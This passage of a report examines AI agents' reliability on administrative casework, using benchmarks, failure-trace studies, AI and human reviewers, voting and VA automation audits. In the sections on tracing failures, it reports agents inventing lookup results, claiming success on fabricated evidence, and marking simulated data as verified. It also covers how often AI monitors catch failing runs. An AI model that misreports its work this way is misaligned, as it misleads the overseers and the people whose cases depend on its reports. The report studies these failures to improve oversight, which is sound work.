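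The drop is still large, but it isn't the usual compounding of errors, because the researchers scored each case separately and a mistake in one didn't automatically fail the others. If the agents had worked through the queue as they did single cases, the average would have stayed near 22.7%. Instead, they opened many cases, saved partial work and left most of them unfinished. In the runs the researchers inspected, the agents typically had 21 cases open at once. They reached a final decision or care plan in only three to eight of the 25 insurer reviews or care management cases in a session.

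Lack of memory doesn't explain this well. GPT-5.5 filled its context in the authorization sessions and had to condense it about five times, but Claude Opus 4.7, which has a much larger context and never filled more than about 70% of it, completed a similar number of cases. The agents did less work on each case, averaging between 10 and 20 tool calls, whereas on single cases GPT-5.5 took 54 steps and Claude Opus 4.7 took 68.

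Mixing cases may also have done some harm. In the reviews and care management sessions, the agents passed an average of 0.4 cases per session. If they finished between three and eight cases per session, about 5–14% of the finished cases were correct, compared with 21% when the same agents worked on such cases one at a time. These numbers are too small to show whether facts from one patient's case leaked into another's. Either way, a harness can easily avoid mixing cases by starting a new session for each one.

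Neither agent submitted any authorization requests, yet both scored 8% on those cases, or two out of 25 on average. Chen and colleagues don't explain this. Most likely, the agents passed cases in which submitting wasn't the right ending. As many as 17 of the 25 call for missing documents or more evidence, and an agent that never submits can't fail those by submitting too early. If so, the 8% partly reflects inaction, and the agents' success rate on cases that were ready to submit was zero.

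### A clinic's agent and an insurer's agent

Chen and colleagues also ran 23 authorization cases with two connected copies of GPT-5.5, one working for the clinic and the other for the insurer. A run passed only if both sides did everything correctly. GPT-5.5 had passed 30.4% of these cases on the clinic's side alone, but it passed none when both sides were included.

The product formula makes this result less surprising. GPT-5.5 passed 32.0% of insurer reviews when it did them separately. If the two halves were independent, it would get both right in about 10% of cases, or roughly two out of 23, and it would have about a one in ten chance of passing none. This comparison is rough because the separate reviews involved different cases and most began partway through the process.

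The details suggest that the agents also failed to move some cases forward, which is a separate problem from making wrong decisions about coverage. In 18 cases, the insurer's agent never completed the physician's decision. Five cases required a call between the clinic's doctor and the insurer's physician, but the clinic's agent never asked for one. Two other cases included an unnecessary call. These failures matter because clinics and insurers may both adopt agents, and a clinic's test of its own agent wouldn't show how often cases stall on the insurer's side.

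### Tax returns and customer accounts

Tax returns are easier to score because every line has a correct value. TaxCalcBench (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can calculate a simplified US federal income tax return when given all the necessary information. Strict scoring requires every line to match exactly, while lenient scoring allows each line to be off by up to $5, since using a formula instead of the official tax table, for example, can produce small differences. Under strict scoring, the best models of mid-2025 got fewer than a third of returns right. They misused the tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility.

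This test covers one stage of the work, as the model doesn't have to collect documents, question the taxpayer or file anything. It does show in a simple form how errors compound, because each line of a return feeds into later ones and a single wrong figure makes the total wrong. The scores are well over a year old, and models have become far better at calculation since then.

For refunds and account changes, the best-known tests are τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. Chen and colleagues point out that each setting in these tests has a single policy document of a few pages, whereas their own handbook has 1,290 documents. An agent can keep a few pages in context throughout a conversation. A high score on τ-bench is therefore relevant to a shop with a short returns policy, but it is little evidence of how well an agent would work for an insurer.

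AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, more closely resembles back-office work. Its tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and personnel, and each places the agent in a simulated company with 47 applications, including customer records, email and chat. The agent receives one instruction and must find the right functions, make dozens of dependent calls, follow several layers of company policy and avoid planted distractions. A program then checks whether every required change took place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model completed 26.0% of a private set of tasks in July, compared with 17.4% for Claude Fable 5, released the month before. Progress is fast, but Opus 5 still failed about three tasks in four and is far from able to work unsupervised.

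Scores are much higher on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in office software, online shops, data analysis and web research. On the corrected version, Toolathlon Verified, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 80.6% and a pass^3 of 73.1%, compared with a pass^3 of about 52% if all the tasks were equally hard and the runs independent. It solved 79 tasks in all three runs, 15 in one or two runs and 14 in none. Like Claude Opus 4.6 on insurer reviews, it usually got the same result each time it repeated a task.

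In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 solved 61.7% of the original Toolathlon tasks and estimated that about a quarter of the tasks were impossible as published. In July, the same model scored 79.3% on the corrected version. Most of that rise probably comes from the repairs to the tasks, so anyone who took the first score as a measure of the agent would have overestimated its failure rate by almost a factor of two.

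### Human baselines and faulty tasks

χ-Bench may have a similar problem. No agent passed 17 of its 75 cases in any of 90 attempts, and nine of the 17 are authorization requests. The researchers ran a reference solution for every case, so each can be completed in principle. But a case can be possible and still depend on a requirement that no agent could reasonably guess. If all 17 were faulty, the highest possible score would be 77%.

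A human baseline helps to separate hard cases from unfair ones. Chen and colleagues asked one healthcare worker who hadn't helped build the test to attempt 15 of the cases. The worker passed 13, including all five authorization requests, and both failures involved interpreting a policy. This is good evidence that a trained person can do much of the work that agents fail. But with only 15 cases, the worker's true success rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, and another worker might do better or worse. Bedi and colleagues published no human score for HealthAdminBench. Experienced staff could well fail many of its tasks, because one missing detail in a note fails the case.

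All the patients in the simulations are synthetic. Bedi and colleagues removed login codes and session timeouts, and their websites never change, so agents avoid obstacles they would face in real work. The simulations also leave out the help that real staff can get from colleagues. Both benchmarks cover only US health insurance. None of the 29 other tests that Chen and colleagues compare with their own covers public benefits, such as disability or unemployment payments, which have different rules, claimants and rights of appeal.

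Companies involved in these benchmarks may have a commercial interest in the results. Several HealthAdminBench researchers work for Kinetic Systems, whose name appears on the model they trained, and the lead researchers on χ-Bench work for Actava AI. Zapier sells automation software. Low scores for general-purpose models can help sell specialised ones, so these companies don't necessarily gain by making today's agents look good. Both healthcare teams have released their simulators and the records of their runs, so outsiders can check the results.

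The absolute scores will soon be out of date, because the main results for both healthcare benchmarks come from models released in the first half of 2026 and developers have since released stronger ones. The differences within each test are more useful to an office. The same model can complete 15% or 52% of tasks depending on its set-up, and agents that handle complete files fairly well almost always fail when something is missing from the file. Before trusting a newer model's higher score, an office should check the model's results on incomplete cases separately.

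## Where errors start and what catches them

Benchmark scores show how many cases fail but not where each one went wrong. To find out, researchers read traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent read, wrote and did. A trace can also show which kind of check might have caught the mistake in time.

### Tracing a failure back to its start

In a study from November 2026, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, and most of the tasks were research questions. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through a run, and a median of two-thirds of the run then passed before the failure showed. In 42% of runs, the fault was a bad decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as the result of a lookup it had never done.

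In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure appeared. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent received that evidence and didn't act on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

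An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents tried to fix something in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these attempts fully removed the incorrect state. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

An example is the agent that renamed its own account, sent its question to the wrong colleague and then waited for Alex Turner's reply, though its run was not among these 95. Evidence of the mistake appeared on its screen twice. But the agent believed Alex had received the question, which made waiting reasonable at every turn, and nothing in the harness forced it to check that belief.

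Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring an agent also leaves outside changes in place, such as the renamed account. Saving the agent's state doesn't detect errors, so something else has to do that first.

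These findings have serious limits. A language model, Claude, annotated all the runs, and the study reports no comparison with annotations made by people using the same method. The closest substitute is a set of existing human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's starting point was within one step of the human label in 59% of them. The study also included only failed runs. A run in which an agent fully corrected its mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out, so the finding about unsuccessful responses was almost inevitable. For the same reason, the study can't show how often agents fix their errors.

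*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. It compared 1,184 failed runs of coding agents with 610 successful ones, and two people reviewed every run and settled the labels a model had drafted. Failures again started early. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7 and the first visible sign of it at about step 16. But 71% of the successful runs also contained at least one error, from which the agent recovered.

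Warning signs, such as error messages, appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. Part of this difference may come from the tasks, since error messages are easier to interpret on easy tasks. Still, the difference suggests that adding more warnings would not help much on its own. In 26% of failed runs, the agent also claimed success based on fabricated evidence, so an office shouldn't rely on an agent's own report that a case is complete.

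Neither study covers casework. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, since 39 of the 170 failures it examines are customer-service runs. In a third of those 39, the root cause was that the agent lacked information it needed from the customer. Misread tool results and departures from instructions each accounted for about a fifth. These runs used GPT-4o, an old model, but misjudging available facts was also the most common cause of failure in Chen and colleagues' insurance cases.

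### Checking fields and sources

Suppose again that the agent handling the scan request has misread the consultation note, so its case file wrongly lists the statement about treatment as ready. Different checks could catch this error at different points, and some would miss it.

The simplest check is validation, in which ordinary software tests each field against a rule. It can reject a diagnosis code that doesn't exist or a member number that differs from the one in the chart. But it would accept the false entry about the statement, which is a valid entry in a valid field. Of the 170 failures that Barke and colleagues labelled, only one had a malformed tool call as its root cause. Validation is still useful, because software usually rejects a malformed call at once and the agent can try again, so such errors rarely cause a run to fail.

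A stricter rule would help more if the harness refused to mark a document as ready unless the entry points to a file and quotes the passage that meets the requirement. Recording where each fact came from is called provenance, and Wang and colleagues judged it the most direct remedy in 20 of their 95 runs, more than any other control. It works best against invented facts, which have no source to quote. The agent in the scan request could still quote the sentence that mentions the scan, but the rule would make its mistake easier to spot, because anyone comparing the quotation with the policy could see that it doesn't explain how the result would affect treatment.

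The agent can also reread its sources just before it submits, while mistakes are still easy to correct. For the scan request, the harness would reopen the policy and the four files and have the agent check whether each requirement is met, without showing it its earlier conclusion. Wang and colleagues judged that checking beliefs against the environment in this way would have applied to 43% of the failures they studied. Rereading should catch careless slips, but the agent may misread the sources the same way again.

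### A second model as reviewer

An independent reviewer, usually another language model, reads the evidence and the agent's work and looks for problems. Wang and colleagues estimated that such a reviewer would have caught 74% of the failures they studied, more than any other control. The estimate is based on the judgement of an annotator who already knew that each run had failed.

A live test by Zhao and colleagues gave much lower figures. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor, showing it the first part of a run and asking whether the agent could still recover. Given only the task's name, the monitor identified 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs. Adding the task's requirements raised this to 28.8%. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures while the agent could still recover. A reviewer of the scan request therefore needs the insurer's policy as well as the agent's record, and even then may miss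 most errors. Unlike the monitor, though, the reviewer can read the complete packet before submission.

AI reviewers find it especially hard to notice missing material. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight designs of AI reviewer would score an accurate clinical note above a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. They did so 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a similar weakness using ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best AI system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions.

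Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had the reviewer first list the facts that the note should contain and then look for each one. One prompt that did this flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission, but also wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. A more elaborate version flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. An insurer's policy already lists the required facts, so a clinic could skip the first step. However, both methods failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. A reviewer could make a similar mistake with the scan request, because the consultation note mentions the scan but doesn't contain the required statement.

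Using several different reviewers can raise the catch rate. Together, Litvak's systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. With this approach, an item is sent for checking if any reviewer flags it, so every added reviewer also adds false alarms. The experiment didn't measure how many, and they could take up a lot of staff time.

### Repeated runs and voting

Voting works differently, because it accepts the answer that most runs give. Suppose three runs of a case each have a 5% chance of error, the errors are independent, and wrong runs all give the same wrong answer. The majority is wrong if two or three of the runs are:

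3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

This is a sevenfold improvement for three times the computation. Patel and colleagues extend the calculation to five runs, where the error rate falls to about 0.1%, and argue that enough votes can make cheap models extremely reliable. They assume the runs' errors are independent because each run uses a different random seed and sampling setting. But all the runs in the scan request read the same misleading sentence in the consultation note, so they can make the same error even with different seeds.

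*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* handles this dependence by adding a shared failure that affects every voter at once. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) lets the voters' error rate differ between normal cases and shared failures. In the simplest version, every run misreads the same share *s* of cases. If *M* is the chance of a wrong majority in the remaining cases, then

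P(wrong result) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *M*

More votes shrink *M* but leave *s* unchanged. The table compares two agents that each get 5% of cases wrong on a single run. The first agent's errors are independent. The second agent misreads the same 2% of cases every time, and the rest of its errors are independent.

| Number of runs | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if every run misreads the same 2% of cases |
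|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 2.27% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 2.03% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 2.00% |

For the second agent, three runs achieve nearly all of the possible improvement. Even if the office submitted only the cases on which all three runs agreed and sent the other 8.7% to staff, 2% of all cases would still go out wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls these errors the shared-error floor. No measure of agreement can detect them because every voter gives the same wrong answer.

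Using models from different companies should reduce the errors they share, but perhaps not by much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Multiple choice exaggerates the overlap because there are few wrong answers to choose from, but many administrative decisions also have only two or three possible answers. The majority vote also gave weak models the same weight as strong ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

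Voting is still useful for catching random slips, such as a mistyped date, and a split vote is a good reason to involve a person. The threshold can also be something other than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) sets the number of votes required according to the harm from wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting something. For instance, an office worried about wrongful denials could let an agent deny a claim only if every run agreed.

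### A million steps without an error

Voting had its most striking success in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which applied a system called MAKER to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils it.

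MAKER gave every move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers that were very long or wrongly formatted, because such answers were more likely to be wrong and the model tended to make them on the same steps. If the model picks the right move with probability *p* and there is only one competing answer, the chance that the right move gets ahead by *k* votes first is

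*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. The chance of completing the whole puzzle is then 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. MAKER made no errors in the actual run.

This puzzle suits voting unusually well. Each prompt contains all the information the model needs, every position has one correct move, and a program can check whether two answers match. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to work out what to do next. Most importantly, the errors were close to independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample steps, no step went wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

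Casework has steps like these, such as copying a code or comparing a date with a six-month limit, and voting should work well on them. It may not help in deciding whether a consultation note amounts to a statement about treatment, because the model may give the wrong answer more often than the right one. If the model is right only 40% of the time, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes lowers its chance of being right to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long process fail. They also describe how to divide up less regular tasks as an open problem.

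### How many errors people catch

Offices often rely on a person to catch what automatic checks miss. Evidence from casework shows more about how long this takes than about how well it works. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines reviews of US food benefits, in which an experienced worker checks a case before the first payment. In one state, checking only a household's income took less than five minutes per case, and a broader check took about seven and a half. But the study is a simulation, and it assumes that reviewers have a 50% chance of correcting the errors in each part of a case they search, and an 80% chance when an AI system has pointed to a specific error.

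Measured catch rates come mainly from medicine, and they vary widely. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and missed, on average, two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost nine-tenths. Speech-recognition errors may be easier to see because they often produce nonsense, while a language model's errors usually read well. An agent's case file is more like the replies to patients, so an office would be unwise to assume that its reviewers will catch almost nine-tenths of errors.

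People seem to have an advantage in spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in a study with planted errors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes, whereas the AI reviewers were close to guessing on them. A person may therefore be most useful for checking whether a packet is complete, though at a catch rate of about a third, they would still miss most gaps.

Reviewers also can't reliably tell when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while overlooking defects that produced no visible failure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking a computer-using agent missed small but important errors in its log. A redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made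 them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy.

People who trust a system because of its good record can fail to catch its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists saw each suggestion before forming their own judgment, as a clerk does when opening a form that an agent has already completed.

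### When errors become rare

None of these experiments tested how people's catch rate changes as errors become rarer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model of what a sensible reviewer would do. The longer someone checks, the likelier they are to find an error if there is one, but each extra minute is worth less when errors are rare. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and one that slips through costs ten hours. A reviewer who knows the agent's error rate and wants to minimise the total time lost would behave as follows:

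| Agent's error rate | Checking time per case | Catch rate | Cases that still go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, improving the agent from a 10% error rate to 1% saves a lot of checking but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. An office that measured a 92% catch rate with the old agent and assumed it would still hold at a 2% error rate would expect 0.17% of cases to go out wrong, but the real figure would be five times higher. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumed search curve, and Lijo found that the final error rate doesn't stay constant under other curves. Even so, a catch rate measured with one agent may not hold for a more accurate one, because reviewers who check less will tend to catch less.

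The model also assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer is given a wrong one, using an AI in place of a person. When its instructions gave a tenth of the true rate, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they gave the true rate. People may react less mechanically, but an office that advertises its agent as nearly perfect could also lead its own staff to check less and miss more errors. The office can measure what share of errors they catch by occasionally planting known ones in the cases they review.

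### What referral costs

Reviewing every case limits how much time an agent can save. Lijo calculates that on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, expert review of every output would cap the speed-up from GPT-5 at 3.6 times, even if no output needed correcting. On short documents, editing an AI draft may save no time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a trial that 17 physicians in Kyoto completed. Those who edited AI drafts of discharge summaries finished about a minute sooner than those who wrote from scratch, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For referral letters, those who edited AI drafts took longer.

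Offices can spend less time on review by referring only some cases to a person, usually those in which the agent reports low confidence. The overall catch rate is then the share of errors referred multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent makes errors in 50 of 1,000 cases and refers 200 cases, including 40 of the 50 errors. At seven and a half minutes each, the reviews take 25 hours. The finished cases still contain 14 errors if the reviewer catches nine-tenths of those referred, and about 37 if the reviewer catches a third.

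The example favors the agent by assuming that its confidence is a good guide to which cases it got wrong. The agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested were no better than chance at this. If the agent's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the 200 referrals would include only about ten errors, and 41 errors would remain even with the better reviewer. An agent that confidently misreads the consultation note won't refer the scan request.

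Telling the reviewer where to look makes each referral cheaper. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags that point to a specific discrepancy. The advantage held under a wide range of assumptions, but the system is hypothetical. The simulation assumes it would find 80% of the errors visible in the file, and nobody has measured whether a real system would. The flags also can't reveal information that was never in the file, such as income from a job the applicant didn't mention.

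When gaps are predictable, an office can refer cases by rule, whatever the agent's confidence. The harness could hold a scan request unless the agent has quoted a passage from each of the four documents and a second reviewer accepts that each passage meets the policy. It would then send the request to the specialist, who can write the missing statement, rather than to a clerk, who could only confirm that it is missing.

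## Audits and reports of systems in use

Most of the tests so far used simulated cases. There is less evidence from offices that already automate their casework. The most careful evidence comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays benefits to veterans and their families. The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), an independent watchdog, has published three audits of automated claims since 2023. In each audit, inspectors reread the files for a sample of real claims and compared the decisions with the law and the department's manual.

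None of the three systems is a language-model agent. The software for survivor and burial benefits extracts facts from documents and applies fixed rules that staff wrote. The software for blood pressure claims only collected evidence, and staff made the decisions. Their error rates therefore don't indicate how often an agent would fail, but the audits show how mistakes arise and persist when software handles real claims.

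### Survivor benefits

The department makes a monthly payment to the survivors of veterans who died of an injury or illness connected to their service. Since May 2020, software has been able to grant these claims without human involvement. It reads the application and the death certificate, applies its rules, authorizes the payment and writes the letter. It can't deny a claim, and it sends any claim it can't grant to staff.

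VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. Inspectors sampled 80 decisions in which high blood pressure was a cause of death, because early checks had suggested these were riskier, and 80 with other causes. High blood pressure accounted for only about an eighth of grants, so the inspectors weighted the two samples to produce estimates for roughly 8,100 decisions.

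They counted three kinds of error. Monetary errors break the law and lead to a wrong payment. Legal errors break a law or regulation, whether or not they affect entitlement. Procedural deficiencies break the department's manual but don't affect entitlement.

| Problem | Sampled decisions affected (of 160) | Best estimate for all 8,119 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision doesn't describe the evidence as required | 160 | 8,119 |
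| Decision lacks the long explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter omits findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary lists information in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Improper payment | 9 | 418 |

Nearly every decision or letter therefore had a legal or procedural deficiency, even though the evidence on file supported most of the grants. The audit's summary reports improper payments in at least 2% of decisions, totaling at least $2.7 million. The inspectors used these lower limits because they had found only nine such errors. Their best estimates are about 5% of decisions and $6.7 million, or about $16,000 per affected decision. The 90% confidence interval for the error rate is 1.5% to 8.8%. The dollar totals combine overpayments with underpayments, such as a missing supplement for a surviving spouse who needs a caregiver.

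The procedural problems vary a lot in importance. An internal summary that lists disabilities in the wrong order is unlikely to harm anyone outside the department. Omitting a favourable finding is more serious. A favourable finding is a fact the department has accepted, for example that the veteran's death was connected to service, and it binds later decision-makers unless it was clearly wrong. Survivors who don't know about the finding are in a weaker position if the department reconsiders their claim.

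The missing long explanations are a weaker criticism. Staff told the inspectors that human processors often used a short version too, and the department dropped the requirement for long ones in March 2025, the same month it heard the findings. Excluding them would barely change the overall result, because all 160 decisions also described the evidence inadequately.

The department says its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements. It argues that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and doesn't specify whether the decision or the letter must contain them. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the inspectors found that most claimants received no favourable findings in either document. The department also questioned how the inspectors had concluded that blood pressure claims were more prone to error. The inspectors replied that they had drawn no such conclusion.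 Their estimates show no real difference between the two samples, since the published weights imply that five of the nine payment errors were in the blood pressure sample and four in the other.

An analyst at the department had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, and the department closed the report that month without changing the software. When the inspectors looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

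Routine quality checks didn't fix this because reviewers use a shorter checklist for automated claims. They check whether the software read the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right decision, but not whether the letter contains what the law requires. The department agreed to revise the checklist, but said it would never match the one for manual claims, which exists to catch "human variance" that rule-based software doesn't have. The lack of human variance is a good reason to check fewer automated claims, but not to check fewer requirements in each one. Reviewers using the full checklist would have found the inadequate evidence lists in the first claim, but with the shorter one they would have missed them even if they had reviewed all 8,100 claims.

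### Burial benefits

VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) covers software that has processed claims for burial benefits since April 2020. These benefits help pay for the funeral, the grave and transporting the body. Inspectors reviewed 150 automated claims from January 2023 to March 2024, choosing only those where the person was eligible for a benefit and the file contained a funeral bill. They estimated that 83% of about 12,500 such claims had an error and that 16% led to an underpayment, for a total of about $1.9 million in underpayments.

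The 83% doesn't apply to all automated burial claims. Funeral bills often include transport costs, and transport was the benefit that the software handled badly. It dealt correctly with the funeral allowance in 90% of the claims and the grave allowance in 95%, but processed transport wrongly in 79%. The transport errors were of three kinds, and some claims had more than one:

- In 32% of claims, the software refused to pay for transport although the claimant was eligible and had sent the evidence. Staff corrected these refusals before the audit.
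- In 11%, an eligible claimant never received the money. These underpayments came to about $743,000.
- In 38%, the department made no decision about transport, and its letter didn't mention the subject.

The 16% is a better guide to harm than the 83%. Staff had already corrected the refusals, and most people who got no decision had answered "no" when the form asked about transport costs, so many of them were probably owed nothing. Transport also accounts for less than two-fifths of the missing money. The rest apparently came from the funeral and grave allowances, where errors were less common but larger.

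All the wrongful refusals occurred because the software had not been updated for a law that took effect on January 5, 2023 and made many more people eligible for transport costs. The software can't read an itemised bill, so it needed a new rule to send these claims to staff. The department had begun preparing an update in August 2022, but it and its lawyers didn't recognise the law's full effect until March 2023, and the new rule didn't take effect until August 2023. The department then reviewed about 5,600 claims by hand, finishing in February 2024.

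Human staff given the same mistaken reading of the law would have made the same error, so automation isn't to blame for the first two months. But the software kept making the error for another five months after the department knew about it. The problem of missing transport decisions lasted even longer. Staff identified it in August 2022 and it appeared in two internal quality reports, but it was still uncorrected in December 2024. The department's checks had worked in this case, but managers told the inspectors that its programmers had competing priorities.

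The right decision was unclear in about 7% of claims. One surviving spouse ticked "no" for transport expenses but enclosed a receipt for $735 of transport. The software relied on the tick. Under one section of the department's manual, a bill could count as a claim for transport, but under another the tick ruled out payment, and staff and managers gave the inspectors conflicting answers about what they would do. The department at first denied that these cases were errors. In December 2024 it told its offices that such bills could count as claims, but maintained that its earlier position had followed the policy in force at the time. The inspectors recorded the $476,000 at stake separately from the confirmed underpayments.

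### Blood pressure claims

The oldest audit, VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), examined a project that began in December 2021 and handled veterans' claims for a higher disability rating for high blood pressure. Software collected blood pressure readings and prescriptions from the veterans' medical records into a summary sheet. A claims processor then had to check all the evidence and decide the claim. Inspectors reviewed 60 of the 183 claims completed by September 2022 and found that 16 of the 60 decisions (27%) were inaccurate.

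The summary sheets left out some readings, got others wrong, omitted medications and didn't show whether a reading came from a stressful emergency room visit. But the inspectors attributed the wrong decisions mainly to the project's guidance to staff. That guidance departed from the department's manual on which readings to treat as typical and when there was enough medical evidence to decide without an examination. The audit is therefore weak evidence that staff copied the software's mistakes. It also didn't compare the claims with similar ones processed without the software, so it can't show whether the project made decisions worse.

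The department's reviewers had reported 100% accuracy for summary sheets that the inspectors found deficient, and a contractor later found faults on every sheet it examined. One of the project's leaders conceded that the reviewers may have been the wrong people for the job because they weren't experts in automation. The department's ordinary quality review had covered only three of the 183 decisions and found no errors. Even if 27% of decisions were wrong, a random sample of three would contain no errors about 39% of the time.

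The department said it had already acted on the recommendations, and the inspectors acknowledged that they had seen an early stage of the work. The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military, reports that the inspector general's office approved the department's improvements in December 2025.

### What carries over to agents

A language-model agent also has to extract facts from documents. Today's models probably read medical records better than the department's 2022 software did. But that software's worst fault was leaving out information, and AI reviewers also have trouble detecting omissions.

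Common-cause errors carry over most directly to agents. An office would run all its claims through the same model, instructions and letter templates, so a flaw in any of them could affect thousands of people. If a clinic's instructions for scan requests cited last year's insurance policy, every request could be wrong in the same way. Agents could also make errors if their instructions were updated late or incorrectly after a change in the law, although rewriting an instruction should take less time than waiting for programmers.

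The department's argument for a shorter checklist is weaker for agents, though offices may also want to check their cases less thoroughly. Unlike software with fixed rules, an agent can handle the same case differently from one run to the next. Reviewers therefore have to check many cases thoroughly to find an agent's occasional errors, whereas one such check is enough to find a faulty template.

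Other features of the audited systems don't carry over to AI agents. A language model might cope in some cases where fixed rules fail. An agent could have read the funeral bill, noticed the $735 and asked which section of the manual applied. But the burial software had 98 reasons for handing a claim to staff as of November 2024, and software of this kind applies its rules the same way every time. Agents are much less dependable about stopping when they should, as their results on Chen and colleagues' incomplete authorization requests showed.

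The inspectors could also trace the transport refusals to a missing rule, and the department could correct them by adding it, whereas rewriting an agent's instructions may make a mistake less common without eliminating it. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Thomas (2026) warned that the opacity of generative AI could make it harder for users and the department to detect errors. Thomas is chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The warning is fair about a model's internal workings, but an office that records everything its agent reads and does can still inspect those records.

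### A disputed tool for claims staff

The Department of Veterans Affairs now uses evidence-gathering software called Automated Decision Support for many more disability claims. The War Horse reports that the software covers more than 170 diagnostic codes. It uses machine learning to find relevant records and show staff which requirements a veteran appears to meet, but staff still make the decision.

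VA officials told Congress in April 2026 that the average claim took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025, and that greater use of AI had not led to more errors. Democrats on the committee disagreed, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). One pointed out that the department's 94% accuracy rate applied to individual issues, and that only 83% of whole claims were free of errors. These figures are consistent with each other, since the product formula gives 83% for a claim with three issues. But neither figure compares claims processed with and without the tool, so they don't show whether AI led to more errors.

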